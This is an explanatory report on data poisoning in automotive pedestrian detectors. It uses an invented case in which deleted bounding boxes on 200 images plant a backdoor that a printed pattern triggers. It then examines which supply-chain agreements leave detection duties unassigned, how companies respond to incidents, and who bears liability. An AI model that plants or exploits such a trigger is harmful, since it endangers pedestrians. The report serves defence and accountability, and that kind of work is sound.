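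An on-site review gives the customer more access while the material stays in the supplier's building. VDA's template already uses this arrangement for documents, and the companies could extend it to images and weights. A scan that takes a few minutes would fit into a visit if the tier-one lets the carmaker's engineers run their software on its computers. Inspecting images takes much longer. At ten seconds per image, one person would need about 28 hours to inspect 10,000 images and more than 800 hours to inspect 300,000.

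Visitors also need to know that they are looking at the right files. The provenance record that CoSAI recommends would help, because visitors can compare its hashes with those of the dataset on the screen. Matching hashes wouldn't show whether the supplier trained the network on that dataset alone. Third parties could also use the record in audits.

A third-party examiner could hold the secrets of both sides. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. TrojAI's testing shows how an examiner might work. Research teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages. The testers ran the scanners on offline machines, using networks the teams had never seen, and sent back the results.

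A carmaker and a tier-one could use the same arrangement. The tier-one would give the examiner its weights, and the carmaker would supply a scanner. The carmaker would not get the weights, and the tier-one could not adjust its network to pass a scanner it hadn't seen. TrojAI's testers also returned log files to each team, but a scanner could copy weights into its log, so the examiner should send the carmaker only a short result in an agreed format.

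The tier-one might not want the examiner to see its weights either. OWASP recommends confidential computing, where available, to hide data and parameters from engineers even while the computer is using them. An examiner could use the same technology to run a scan without seeing the weights. It would be less suitable for inspecting images, since a person has to look at them.

An examiner can only test what the companies hand over. If the model provider withholds its original images, or the annotation contractor will not name its subcontractor, the examiner is as limited as the tier-one. Its scanners also miss the same kinds of backdoor as anyone else's. Its result applies to only one version of the network, so a supplier that retrains the network every few months would need a new examination each time.

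## Which duties do the two agreements leave unassigned?

An examiner can test only what the companies hand over, so the examination depends heavily on what each company agreed to do beforehand. The invented example can show how much of that work an ordinary development interface agreement (DIA) and an ordinary cybersecurity interface agreement (CIA) would cover.

Suppose the carmaker and the tier-one supplier have signed both agreements. Their DIA is the common kind that Applied FuSa describes, a table that lists ISO 26262 documents and who produces each one. Their CIA follows the VDA template. Further down the chain, the companies have only commercial contracts. The tier-one bought the images from the data vendor under a purchase contract. It hired the annotation contractor under a service contract that allows label errors in up to 1 per cent of images, and it accepted a standard licence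 when it downloaded the pretrained network. The annotation contractor made its own arrangement with the subcontractor.

It is hard to know how typical this is, because companies rarely publish such agreements. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, but they warn that these documents leave out private deals. Their search also started from 36 large model providers, so it could easily have missed a small labelling office.

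### Who holds each duty?

The table below lists eleven duties that would help prevent, detect or report poisoning. For each duty, the second column names the company that knows the most about the problem and has the most control over it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI supply chains in general, assigning responsibility according to each company's contribution to a risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

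| Duty | Best-placed company | Nearest entry in the DIA | Nearest entry in the CIA | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the annotators | Subcontractor | None | None | Nobody |
| Limit and log each annotator's access | Subcontractor | None | None | Nobody |
| Name every company that labels images | Annotation contractor | None | None | Nobody |
| Keep hashes and origin records for the images | Data vendor, then tier-one | Configuration management | Tool management | Nobody |
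| Guard the pretrained network's original training data | Model provider | None | None | Nobody |
| Inspect images and labels for triggers | Tier-one | Verification report | Test report | Nobody |
| Scan the pretrained network on arrival | Tier-one | Software component qualification | Bill of materials | Nobody |
| Scan the detector after its last round of training | Tier-one | Verification report | Test report | Nobody |
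| Analyse poisoning as a threat | Tier-one, with facts from its suppliers | None | Threat analysis (TARA) | Carmaker, if its analysis covers training |
| Report a suspicion of poisoning | Whoever notices | Safety managers' names | Incident contacts | Carmaker and tier-one, to each other |
| Test the camera unit against its requirements | Tier-one | Verification report | Test report | Tier-one |

The two agreements leave eight of the eleven duties unassigned. A careful tier-one might scan its networks anyway, but one that skips the scan to save a week breaks neither agreement. A court might still decide later that it should have done the scan.

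The responsibility matrix makes the tier-one responsible for a test report, but that report may not cover backdoors. The tier-one might only test whether the detector finds pedestrians in rain and at dusk, then send the short version of the report to the carmaker. A manager reading the matrix could still easily conclude that somebody is looking for backdoors. Similarly, a bill of materials may list the pretrained network and its version without anyone having to scan the network.

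Incident reporting works only near the top of the supply chain. Suppose an annotator at the subcontractor notices that bounding boxes keep disappearing from pedestrians next to a certain printed pattern. The annotator can tell a supervisor, but the supervisor has not agreed with anyone to pass the report on. The incident contacts are listed in a document that the carmaker and the tier-one supplier signed and the subcontractor has never seen.

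Practitioners report similar omissions in agreements about conventional parts. *The Development Interface Agreement playbook*, from the engineering consultancy LHP, lists four common reasons why DIAs fail audits, including failure to cover tools and data handoffs and the lack of a working procedure for updates. It mainly addresses requirements and test records, not training images. Sii Poland considers unstated assumptions the most common root cause of failure in CIAs. In the invented example, the carmaker could assume that the tier-one scans the pretrained network, while the tier-one assumes that the model provider already did.

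There are at least five plausible explanations for the gaps, and they account for different rows of the table.

### Data and labels as parts of a vehicle

The two standards use the terms "item", "element" and "component" for vehicle systems and their parts, and a folder of labelled images does not clearly count as any of these. Rabe (2026) argues in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 lack explicit mechanisms for managing datasets. Rabe also surveyed published methods for developing safety-critical machine learning and found that most of the effort goes into training and verifying models, and much less into managing data.

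A company that builds its DIA by copying the standard's list of documents will therefore have no row for the dataset. The omission probably persists because people fill in most templates without rethinking them.

It explains less about what the companies could have agreed. A DIA can include any activity or information the parties choose, and ISO/PAS 8800 now describes a dataset life cycle they can refer to. In an article on that document, LHP advises companies to treat every dataset as a safety artefact, with version control and a traceable link to the system's requirements. The life cycle it describes includes annotation. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, ISO began a project in June 2026 on applying the document to particular uses in cars, so more examples may follow.

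The definitions also don't explain the gaps about neural networks. The finished detector is software in a camera unit, which both standards plainly cover, and both agreements already have rows for testing it, but neither requires anyone to scan it for a backdoor. The fact that data isn't a vehicle part therefore can't be the only reason duties are left unassigned.

### Two-party and multi-party agreements

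If the carmaker adds a row about vetting annotators to an interface agreement, it binds the tier-one supplier, which employs no annotators. The duty still has to be extended to the labelling office, and practitioners disagree about whether more companies should sign the same agreement.

Sii Poland wants a separate CIA for each pair of companies. It says a project with one carmaker, one tier-one supplier and two tier-two suppliers needs three CIAs, and its advice on putting all four companies in one template is "DON'T!" Applied FuSa accepts a DIA among several suppliers as long as every interface is clear. LHP also defines a DIA as an agreement between two or more parties.

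The two sides seem to have different problems in mind. A tier-one supplier arguing with its customer over who pays for a penetration test needs a clear contract with that customer, while a carmaker worried about a labelling office three contracts away needs a commitment from that office.

With two-party agreements, a duty must be kept in three negotiations to reach the subcontractor, first between carmaker and tier-one, then between tier-one and contractor, and finally between contractor and subcontractor. If each pair kept the duty intact four times out of five (an invented figure), it would reach the subcontractor about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). People in the industry describe losses of this kind. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that labelling requirements pass through several companies and that annotators often don't know what the labels are for.

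A shared agreement would let the subcontractor promise the carmaker directly that it vets its staff. It would also have costs:

- The tier-one would have to reveal its suppliers to the carmaker, which might then approach them itself.
- Every company would have to approve each change, and even two companies often need months to agree on a CIA.
- A contractor that changes subcontractors often could replace one before the others had finished signing.

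Sii Poland's fallback option, a single document with a page for each pair of companies, looks like a reasonable compromise. Each promise is still between only two companies, but all the companies sign the whole document, so the carmaker can see whether there is a page for the subcontractor.

Two-party agreements can extend below the tier-one supplier, since both standards also apply further down the chain. LHP points out that ISO 26262 makes no exception for informal relationships with sub-suppliers. A contractor that has promised to vet annotators can demand the same promise from its subcontractor.

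The two-party format could explain why nobody vets the annotators, logs their access or names the subcontractor. It cannot explain why nobody scans the detector, because the tier-one signed both agreements with the carmaker and has the detector on its own computers.

### How far along the chain can a company see?

A company can pass a duty only to suppliers it knows about. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the businesses those deal with, but may know nothing about the rest. In the invented example, the tier-one is one step from the carmaker, the annotation contractor is two, and the subcontractor is three, which puts it just beyond the carmaker's horizon.

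Cobbe and colleagues start from the problem of many hands, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computer systems in 1996. In her account, the people involved mostly belonged to one group or organisation. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI systems now often come from several organisations, each of which keeps control of its own part, and that usually none of them controls the whole chain. They add that some companies influence the result much more than others, and that accountability should reflect what each one actually does.

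Under data-protection law, companies that jointly control personal data must agree on how to divide their legal duties. Cobbe and colleagues ask how they could do this when they may not know of each other. A carmaker faces the same difficulty with an interface agreement if it has never heard of the labelling subcontractor.

Knowledge can also fail to pass from supplier to customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* attributes this partly to commercial confidentiality and partly to suppliers who don't realise they have created a risk. A subcontractor that thinks it is labelling photographs for a map company would have little reason to report a few odd bounding boxes. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) argues more generally that spreading development over many companies blurs their responsibilities, which makes it harder to enforce quality controls or assign liability. Outsourcing and supply chains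 also appear in *No One to Blame* (2026), which sorts the conditions that prevent accountability for AI into nine categories.

This research is about AI in general, and Cobbe and colleagues concentrate on AI services that customers use over the internet, where the companies and data flows keep changing. The car industry may be easier to manage, because a carmaker usually buys a camera unit for years at a time and can insist on a list of suppliers before it signs.

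The law firm Gilbert + Tobin finds Cobbe and colleagues persuasive but says critics of standard contracts may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate many separate two-party contracts in a chain that keeps changing. This is a serious problem for a small firm that pays for AI per request, but less so for a carmaker, whose purchasing department negotiates contracts with suppliers all the time.

### Public datasets and open models

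The tier-one in the invented example downloaded the model under a standard licence it could not negotiate, and the model provider promised nothing about the pictures it had used for training. With a public dataset, there may not even be a single company to negotiate with. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI systems, notes that several organisations and individuals may gather and curate the training data, and that some of it may come from public datasets.

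Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI service providers typically offer customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts. So a tier-one that pays a large provider for a vision network may be no more able to demand records of the training images than one that downloads a network for free.

Nobody has promised to guard the network's original training data, because there is no willing counterparty. Nobody has to scan the network when it arrives either, but the lack of a counterparty doesn't explain that gap, since the tier-one can run a scan without the provider's help and the carmaker can ask it to. Because the weights are open, the carmaker could also download the same weights and scan them itself.

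The explanation also does not apply to the other suppliers, because the data vendor and the annotation contractor are businesses that sign contracts. Of the eight unassigned duties, only the one about the original training data is unassigned because there was nobody to sign for it.

### Safety teams and security teams

Poisoning concerns both safety and security, so a safety engineer and a security engineer could each reasonably assume that the other is handling it.

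People who work on safety tend to think about mistakes. Saeeda and colleagues showed their list of 18 annotation errors to four practitioners. A carmaker's safety expert called it a "failure-mode catalogue" and compared it to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method of listing how parts can fail and what happens when they do. Saeeda and colleagues give causes such as tired annotators, unclear instructions and too much trust in automatic labels. None of the 18 types is sabotage, so a safety team could use the whole list as a checklist without considering an attacker.

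*What's my role?* cites Cooper's argument that people can use the inevitability of bugs in machine learning to avoid responsibility for them. Cooper was discussing systems that are not safety-critical, but a labelling company could make much the same excuse for 200 missing boxes in a million images.

Similarly, LHP's advice on who should own a DIA within a company divides the work among engineering, functional safety, quality and procurement, and does not mention the security team. LHP also says that procurement staff write many DIAs, and that engineers review them only after the companies have signed.

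Security teams use templates that focus on the vehicle. VDA's suggested tests check for weaknesses in the component and its interfaces, and ISO/SAE 21434 excludes the servers where annotators work.

This explanation fits the rows that the other explanations don't cover. The tier-one has the images, the labels and both networks, and it has signed both agreements, but neither agreement requires anyone to look for triggers or scan for backdoors. If the safety team tests for errors and the security team tests for intrusions into the camera unit, those rows would stay empty even if one company did all the work itself.

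The evidence is indirect, however. It is hard to find a study that asked a carmaker's safety and security staff which of them was responsible for poisoned data. Security specialists have also written a good deal about the subject, including guidance from ETSI, CoSAI and the Australian Signals Directorate, and a security team that keeps up with such guidance would know about the risk.

The teams may also know about poisoning but be behind with their work, and so not have reached it when the agreements were ready to sign. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They treat safety and cybersecurity together, as requirements that keep changing while companies struggle to update their evidence. One software engineer said that a risk analysis gives different scores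 as tools and methods change, so the company has to adapt its testing.

### Can buyers say what good data is?

Another possibility is that carmakers and suppliers cannot describe good data precisely enough for a contract. The main evidence comes from Heyn and colleagues, who interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven group sessions of 90 to 120 minutes each. They sorted the answers into categories and presented these at a workshop in Gothenburg, where 25 people from the industry, including five of the interviewees, voted on which categories mattered most.

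The interviewees had trouble defining quality for both images and labels. They wanted variety in the images but had no agreed way to measure it. One asked how to tell whether a dataset had enough children and enough variety among them. Another worried less about boxes being two pixels out than about hundreds of annotators interpreting the instructions differently and giving the same type of object different classes in different images. The workshop participants agreed, giving consistency 16 per cent of the 31 votes on annotation, the highest share, and pixel precision none.

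This made contracts difficult too. A supplier-side interviewee said carmakers push for clearer quality metrics, but suppliers find these very hard to define. Someone who worked on annotation asked what counts as success when building a model, since the answer determines how precise the labels need to be.

The workshop participants cast 46 votes on how companies work together. These were some of the results:

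| Category | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Tools | 22% |
| Transparency | 20% |
| Collaboration | 15% |
| Contracts | 7% |
| Legal aspects | 7% |
| Negotiations | 4% |
| Risk of litigation | 4% |

The 46 votes are only weak evidence that contracts are a minor concern. Contracts received about three votes, and tools and transparency were one vote apart. The interviewees who helped produce the categories were mostly engineers, product owners and data scientists, with one compliance officer and no lawyer or purchasing manager. People who negotiate contracts for a living might have voted differently.

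The high score for transparency is also relevant to contracts, because an agreement could give the customer better access to details of the supplier's development and quality assurance. A safety engineer said that a normal supplier shows its development details only at joint reviews on its own premises, because they are intellectual property. Another interviewee said that a company receiving labels has to rely on the supplier's account of how it guarantees their quality.

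Heyn and colleagues recommend that carmakers avoid their usual purchasing process for data-heavy projects. They prefer development partnerships with less bureaucracy, in which the companies work out the data specification as they go along. One interviewee's company had already chosen suppliers partly because it could talk to them and make changes without immediately starting a commercial discussion. This may well produce better data, but it could also mean that the companies write fewer duties down. For example, a labelling firm may be on friendly terms with its customer but never have promised to report a suspicious file.

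The interviews are more than four years old and cover only the Swedish car industry, although Heyn and colleagues argue that the industry's international ties make it representative. Two of them worked for companies in the business, Zenseact and the annotation company Kognic. The biggest limitation for poisoning is that the study is about quality, and none of the categories in these votes concerned tampering. The results can therefore show that buyers struggle to specify good labels, but not that this is why they fail to guard against an attacker.

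Later interviews suggest that the difficulty has continued. A quality expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that customers find it hard to compare providers because there is no universal benchmark. Another interviewee thought it impossible to write unambiguous labelling requirements because the images are ambiguous. More detail does not always help, and a perception expert complained about guidelines that ran to 140 pages.

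Saeeda and Abraham add that when engineers retrain a network, its behavior can drift away from the written requirements. A contract that refers to those requirements would then describe an older detector. These later studies are not fully independent of Heyn and colleagues' work, because researchers at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg led all of them.

Money may matter as much as definitions. One interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. Another said that reviewing so much data by hand was not economically viable. A buyer might know exactly which checks it wants and still leave them out of the contract to avoid paying for them.

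Some companies do specify labelling in detail. Saeeda and colleagues found carmakers and suppliers using version-controlled guidelines, measuring how often annotators agree, and drawing on ISO/IEC 5259, a series of standards on data quality for machine learning. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a dedicated way to write such requirements.

Most of the unassigned duties don't require a definition of good data. A data vendor can compute a hash for every image without knowing whether the images are useful. An annotation contractor can name its subcontractor and log who changed which label. A tier-one can run a particular scanner on a given version of the network and keep the result. The customer can check afterwards whether each company did what it promised.

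Inspecting images and labels for triggers, by contrast, would require the companies to agree on how many images to inspect, what should make a reviewer suspicious, and how to tell a planted error from an ordinary one. The tier-one's 1 per cent limit on label errors does not specify any of these.

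## Who must act when a backdoor is found in vehicles on the road?

Suppose that in the invented example nobody inspected the 200 images or scanned the detector, and the carmaker has sold 300,000 cars with the camera unit. A security researcher tapes the printed pattern to a post beside a pedestrian dummy, and one of the cars drives into the dummy without braking. The researcher sends the carmaker a video.

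The carmaker is legally expected to respond, but it cannot retrain the detector itself. It needs the tier-one supplier for most of the technical work, and that supplier needs records from companies whose contracts may have ended.

| Step | Who can do it | Nearest row in the VDA template |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the report (triage) | Carmaker and tier-one | Sources, triggers, cybersecurity events |
| Confirm the trigger | Tier-one, with tests by the carmaker | Vulnerability analysis |
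| Trace the poison | Tier-one, with its own suppliers | None |
| Warn other buyers | Tier-one, data vendor, model provider | None |
| Restrict the feature | Carmaker | Incident response plan |
| Retrain the detector | Tier-one | Evidence of managed vulnerabilities |
| Renew the approvals | Tier-one and carmaker | Test, assessment and validation reports |
| Update the cars | Carmaker | Incident response plan |

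### What the law requires of the carmaker

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, requires the carmaker to continually monitor for attacks and vulnerabilities, including in cars already on the road. Under the current text, which includes amendments in effect since 10 January 2025, the carmaker must act "within a reasonable timeframe" to mitigate those that need a response. The regulation does not define that timeframe in days. At least once a year, the carmaker must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the carmaker's cybersecurity certificate, and the carmaker may then lose the type approval.

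The carmaker must also manage risks from suppliers, and collect and verify information "through the supply chain". The regulation's list of threats includes hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A backdoored detector fits that description, although training data is not among the examples. The carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on "contracted suppliers". It has no contract with the labelling subcontractor, but that is a weak excuse for knowing nothing about it, because the duty to collect and verify information refers to the whole supply chain.

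Regulation 155 does not impose these duties on the tier-one. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, and they must pass security requirements down to suppliers that could introduce a risk. The tier-one's duty to help therefore depends largely on its contract. That could change under a British proposal from April 2026, listed on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, for separate approval of components. If the UN adopts it, the maker of a camera unit could hold its own approval, with duties to monitor and respond.

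Recall law also places the first duty to act on the manufacturer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) governs vehicle approval and market surveillance. A manufacturer whose vehicle presents a serious risk must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the authorities. A company that holds the approval for a component counts as that component's manufacturer.

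The United States does not apply Regulation 155. A carmaker there must notify the road-safety regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, and must then offer owners a free remedy. If several carmakers have installed the same defective part, the part's maker and each carmaker must report it. A tier-one supplier that sells a backdoored detector to several carmakers could therefore have to report it as well. None of these rules lets the carmaker wait until it knows who planted the backdoor.

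In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after two researchers reported that they had taken control of a Jeep remotely. The fault was in conventional software, and the company could fix it with a patch.

### Is it a security incident or a camera that missed someone?

The researcher's video could easily reach the wrong department. Customer-service staff may treat what it shows as a known limit of the camera, and security staff may look for signs of an intrusion and find none.

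Under VDA's template, both companies choose sources of security information and agree on how much information is enough to trigger a response. They then decide whether they have an event or already an incident. For a learned component, they could agree in advance that any repeatable failure linked to one visual pattern counts as a trigger. Without such a rule, each company may wait for the other to call the failure an incident.

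ISO 26262 provides a second route. It uses the term "safety anomaly" for a condition that departs from expectations and can lead to harm, whatever the cause. Companies need a process to ensure that anomalies are reported to the people responsible and resolved, and they must monitor safety in the field. A detector's repeated failure to detect a pedestrian qualifies as an anomaly even if nobody suspects an attack. The safety team can therefore start work while the security team is still investigating.

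Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs. These records may help less than usual, because a detector that misses a pedestrian records the same thing as it would for an empty pavement. The carmaker might find earlier cases by looking for moments when the radar registered an object that the camera did not.

### Confirming the trigger

The tier-one then needs to find out whether the pattern causes the failure. It could film the same dummy in the same place with the pattern beside it, with other posters of similar size, and with nothing. Suppose the detector finds the dummy in 98 of 100 runs with nothing beside it, in 97 with other posters, and in 4 with the pattern. Glare or a cluttered background would not explain that difference, but the weakness could still be one that nobody planted.

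The tier-one should repeat the test on every version of the detector it has released. If version 2 passes and version 3 fails, the companies know roughly when the fault was introduced and which cars don't have it.

A carmaker deciding whether to recall 300,000 cars needs the test images and results in addition to the short vulnerability analysis that VDA's exchange rule provides. Sii Poland says that companies often overlook incident response and vulnerability management in their cybersecurity interface agreements (CIAs). It recommends agreeing on response times for information requests and fixes, deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities, and how to escalate incidents. If the agreement sets no response time, the carmaker may have to meet a legal deadline without being able to hold its tier-one supplier to one.

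### Tracing the poison to a dataset version

The 200 images are much easier to find now than before the sale, because reviewers know the pattern and can search for it with software. The tier-one can compare the results with its records to find out where the poison came from.

| Finding | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| A detector built from the same pretrained network, but with different images, has the same fault | Model provider |
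| The poisoned images match the hashes from the vendor's delivery | Data vendor, or whoever put the pattern up in the street |
| The poisoned images changed after delivery | Annotation contractor or tier-one |
| Someone drew the pedestrian boxes and later deleted them | The person or account behind the deletions |
| Retraining on the same data gives a detector without the fault | Tier-one's training process or the installed file |

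These findings only suggest where to look. An attacker may have used a colleague's account, and training runs can differ by chance. To check whether the images caused the fault, the tier-one can train a detector without them and repeat the road test.

All this depends on records that may no longer exist. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to keep its approval documents available for at least ten years after production ends, but those documents need not include training images or label histories. The data vendor's licence may have required the tier-one to delete the images, or the subcontractor may have gone out of business. VDA's template has no row for keeping training data after release.

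### Who warns the other buyers?

The data vendor may have sold the same images to other tier-ones, and thousands of companies may have downloaded the pretrained network. The carmaker probably doesn't know who these other users are. Its cybersecurity interface agreement covers only the carmaker and the tier-one, and Regulation 155 requires it to report to an authority, not to its competitors' suppliers.

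ISO 26262 is more helpful here because the last step of its supplier clause requires a party that learns of a safety-related event to report it promptly, as the supply agreement specifies. It also calls for an analysis, which should consider similar products and other parties that might have them. A tier-one supplier with a development interface agreement (DIA) could use this analysis to identify other carmakers that might be affected. The data vendor has only a purchase contract and has not promised to report or analyze such events.

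Confidentiality can also delay a warning. The tier-one may need the carmaker's permission to share test results, and the companies will not want to publish the pattern, since anyone could then print it. They can instead send other buyers the dataset's version number and the hashes of the affected files, which buyers can check against their own records.

No poisoned vehicle component appears to have been publicly documented. The closest real case for a pedestrian detector involved malicious code in a model supplier's software, not poisoned images. In December 2024, attackers tampered with releases from Ultralytics, the company behind the widely used YOLO object detectors, so that installing an affected version also installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Ultralytics published a replacement, but it also contained malicious code because the attackers had compromised the build process.

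Ultralytics customers could check their version number against a public warning, but a carmaker whose tier-one had used the package might not have known that the warning applied to it. Retraining could also fail the way the replacement release did. If the tier-one sends new images to the same subcontractor before finding out how the original data was poisoned, the new data may be poisoned too.

### Should the carmaker switch the feature off?

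The carmaker has to protect people before a new detector is ready. It could stop selling the car, warn drivers, make the system rely more on radar, or turn off automatic braking for pedestrians.

Turning the feature off also creates risk. If it prevents five serious collisions a month across the 300,000 cars and the repair takes four months, switching it off would allow about 20 serious collisions to protect against an attacker who may never put up the pattern. That could still be the right choice if someone has published the pattern or is already using it. A partial restriction, such as greater reliance on radar, may be better if the tier-one can show that it works.

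The tier-one knows which restrictions are technically possible, but the carmaker is responsible for the whole vehicle and should decide. ISO/SAE 21434 requires a response plan for each incident that sets out the remedial actions, who is responsible for them, and how the companies will communicate. VDA's template has a row for this plan, but unlike most rows, it has no explanatory note. Two companies that fill in only the letters could discover during an emergency that they never agreed who can order a restriction.

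Reverting to an earlier detector works only if that version predates the poisoning. If a restriction is sent as a software update, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the carmaker to assess whether it disables functions defined in legislation, such as automatic emergency braking, which the EU requires on new cars.

### Why is retraining harder than patching software?

Programmers can repair an ordinary software bug by changing the faulty lines and testing the result, but a neural network has no faulty lines to change. The 200 images influenced its weights during training, and deleting them from the dataset afterwards does not change those weights.

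Fine-tuning the existing detector on clean images may leave the backdoor in place, so it is safer to remove the poisoned images and train again from a network that was never trained on them. If the poison came from the model provider, the tier-one needs a different pretrained network and has to repeat the whole adaptation.

Retraining can also change behaviour that had nothing to do with the backdoor. The new detector may detect pedestrians beside the pattern but miss more cyclists at night. The tier-one therefore has to repeat the tests for rain, darkness, children and partly hidden people, as well as the test for the trigger. It should also scan the new detector for other backdoors, since the attacker could have planted more than one.

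A supplier that has lost the original data cannot remove 200 images from it. It must license or record new images and pay for new labels, and the resulting detector may behave quite differently. The development contract may have ended, and the engineers may be working on another product. According to VDA's German-language position paper *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025), long-term support also forces companies to keep old development tools running and occupies scarce specialists. VDA was arguing on its members' behalf for shorter support duties, but the difficulty is plausible for a detector trained with ten-year-old software.

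If the tier-one can't or won't retrain the model, the carmaker still has dangerous cars on the road. It could buy a detector from another supplier, but that detector might not run on the camera unit's processor, and replacing hardware in 300,000 cars is a much larger job than sending them a software update.

### Approving and installing the new detector

ISO 26262 treats the new detector as a change, so the companies must analyse its effects and repeat the safety work it invalidates. For an ordinary patch, engineers can often show that most of the code is untouched and keep the earlier test results. That is difficult when training may have altered every weight. The security team must also update the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which evidently left out this attack or rated it too low.

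A tier-one that assessed its own original work is a poor choice as the sole assessor of the repair. The carmaker can ask an independent assessor to examine how the poison got in, how the tier-one searched for it, and whether the new detector passes the trigger test.

The carmaker may also have to notify the approval authority, because Regulation 155 requires notice of changes that affect the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for more assessment and a new test report, so a retrained detector does not automatically need a new type approval.

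For the update itself, the UN (2021) defines software as "digital data and instruction", which plainly includes a file of weights. Under the original text of Regulation 156, the carmaker must have processes to:

- identify which vehicles need the update and confirm that it is compatible with them;
- assess whether it affects approved systems, or whether earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle;
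- protect the update from manipulation before it goes out;
- record that it passed verification and validation.

These processes help the carmaker find every car with version 3 of the detector. The tier-one has to say which dataset was used to train version 3, because the processes don't include that information.

If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Here the previous version contains the backdoor, so the carmaker should keep its restriction in place on each car until the new detector is running. The carmaker must also be able to tell owners whether the update succeeded.

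The rules for older cars are still developing. In November 2025, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. A proposal from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would change 13 UN regulations. It would let a carmaker seek approval for separate software versions for registered and new cars, and make clear that it can still extend an approval for updates after production ends. This would help a carmaker repair a model it no longer builds.

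### How long does the supplier have to help?

Regulation 155 applies to a vehicle type until the last car of that type is off the road. The activities in ISO/SAE 21434, including vulnerability analysis, incident response and updates, continue only until cybersecurity support ends, which can be much earlier. A camera supplier might promise support until 2036 for a car that some owners still drive in 2045.

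VDA's template has a row for how the companies announce the end of support. According to its note, the companies should tell each other when outside circumstances limit their ability to react, but the note sets no minimum support period. VDA's position paper points out that neither Regulation 155 nor ISO/SAE 21434 sets minimum requirements for what carmaker and supplier agree about this period. It adds that support for standard software and open-source software often lasts only a limited time. The provider of a free pretrained network may offer no support.

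VDA considers it impossible in practice to support cars until the last one is scrapped, even with contracts along the supply chain. It wants Regulation 155 to include an end date for cybersecurity support, which manufacturers could set separately for different parts of the vehicle. Functions that affect driving would form a separate category. After the end date, carmakers would only monitor their products passively, under their general duty to observe them. Associations representing independent garages and parts suppliers reject a binding end date.

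In May 2026, Germany asked at the UN for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and on what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer goes out of business.

An end date for support would make suppliers' costs more predictable, but it would not remove a backdoor that nobody had found by then. VDA acknowledges that companies in the supply chain may no longer have the necessary expertise and tools after support ends. If a researcher reported the pattern in 2040, the carmaker might be able to confirm the fault but have no supplier able to retrain the detector.

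## Who pays when a poisoned component causes harm?

Suppose someone puts up the printed pattern at a crossing, and one of the 300,000 cars hits a pedestrian there before the carmaker has updated it. The pedestrian will want compensation. The companies will also have to settle which of them pays for that and for the recall.

Product liability law determines which companies the pedestrian can claim from, and the companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. Their contracts with each other largely determine how they then divide the loss.

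In Europe, where drivers must carry insurance, the driver's insurer will often pay the pedestrian first. It may then take over the pedestrian's claim and pursue the carmaker.

### The new EU rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable when a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software, including AI systems, now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

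The new rules cover only products that reach the market from that date, so two identical cars could fall under different laws. The 1985 law already treated a car and its camera unit as products, so product liability still applies to earlier cars, but the injured person has less help proving their case. A software update can bring an older car under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification", which roughly means that it changes the car's performance or purpose in an unforeseen way and alters the risk. Installing a detector retrained only to remove a backdoor probably doesn't qualify.

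Some countries will be late in adopting the EU Product Liability Directive into national law. The German parliament passed its law in October, as Nicolas reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's survey of central and south-eastern Europe, Austria had only a ministry draft in November, and Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November. A directive binds states, not private companies, so an injured pedestrian in a late country may have to rely on the old national law for a while.

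The Directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover property used only for work, the defective product itself or purely financial loss. A carmaker therefore cannot use it to recover the cost of a recall.

### What does the pedestrian have to prove?

The pedestrian must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless or find out who poisoned the images.

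A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as automatic emergency braking, a court also considers whether it failed to do so. A warning in the manual that the camera can miss pedestrians does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe. It would also be hard for the carmaker to excuse a detector that misses people beside one particular pattern on the grounds that no camera finds every pedestrian. A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, so tests on another car with the same detector could help the pedestrian.

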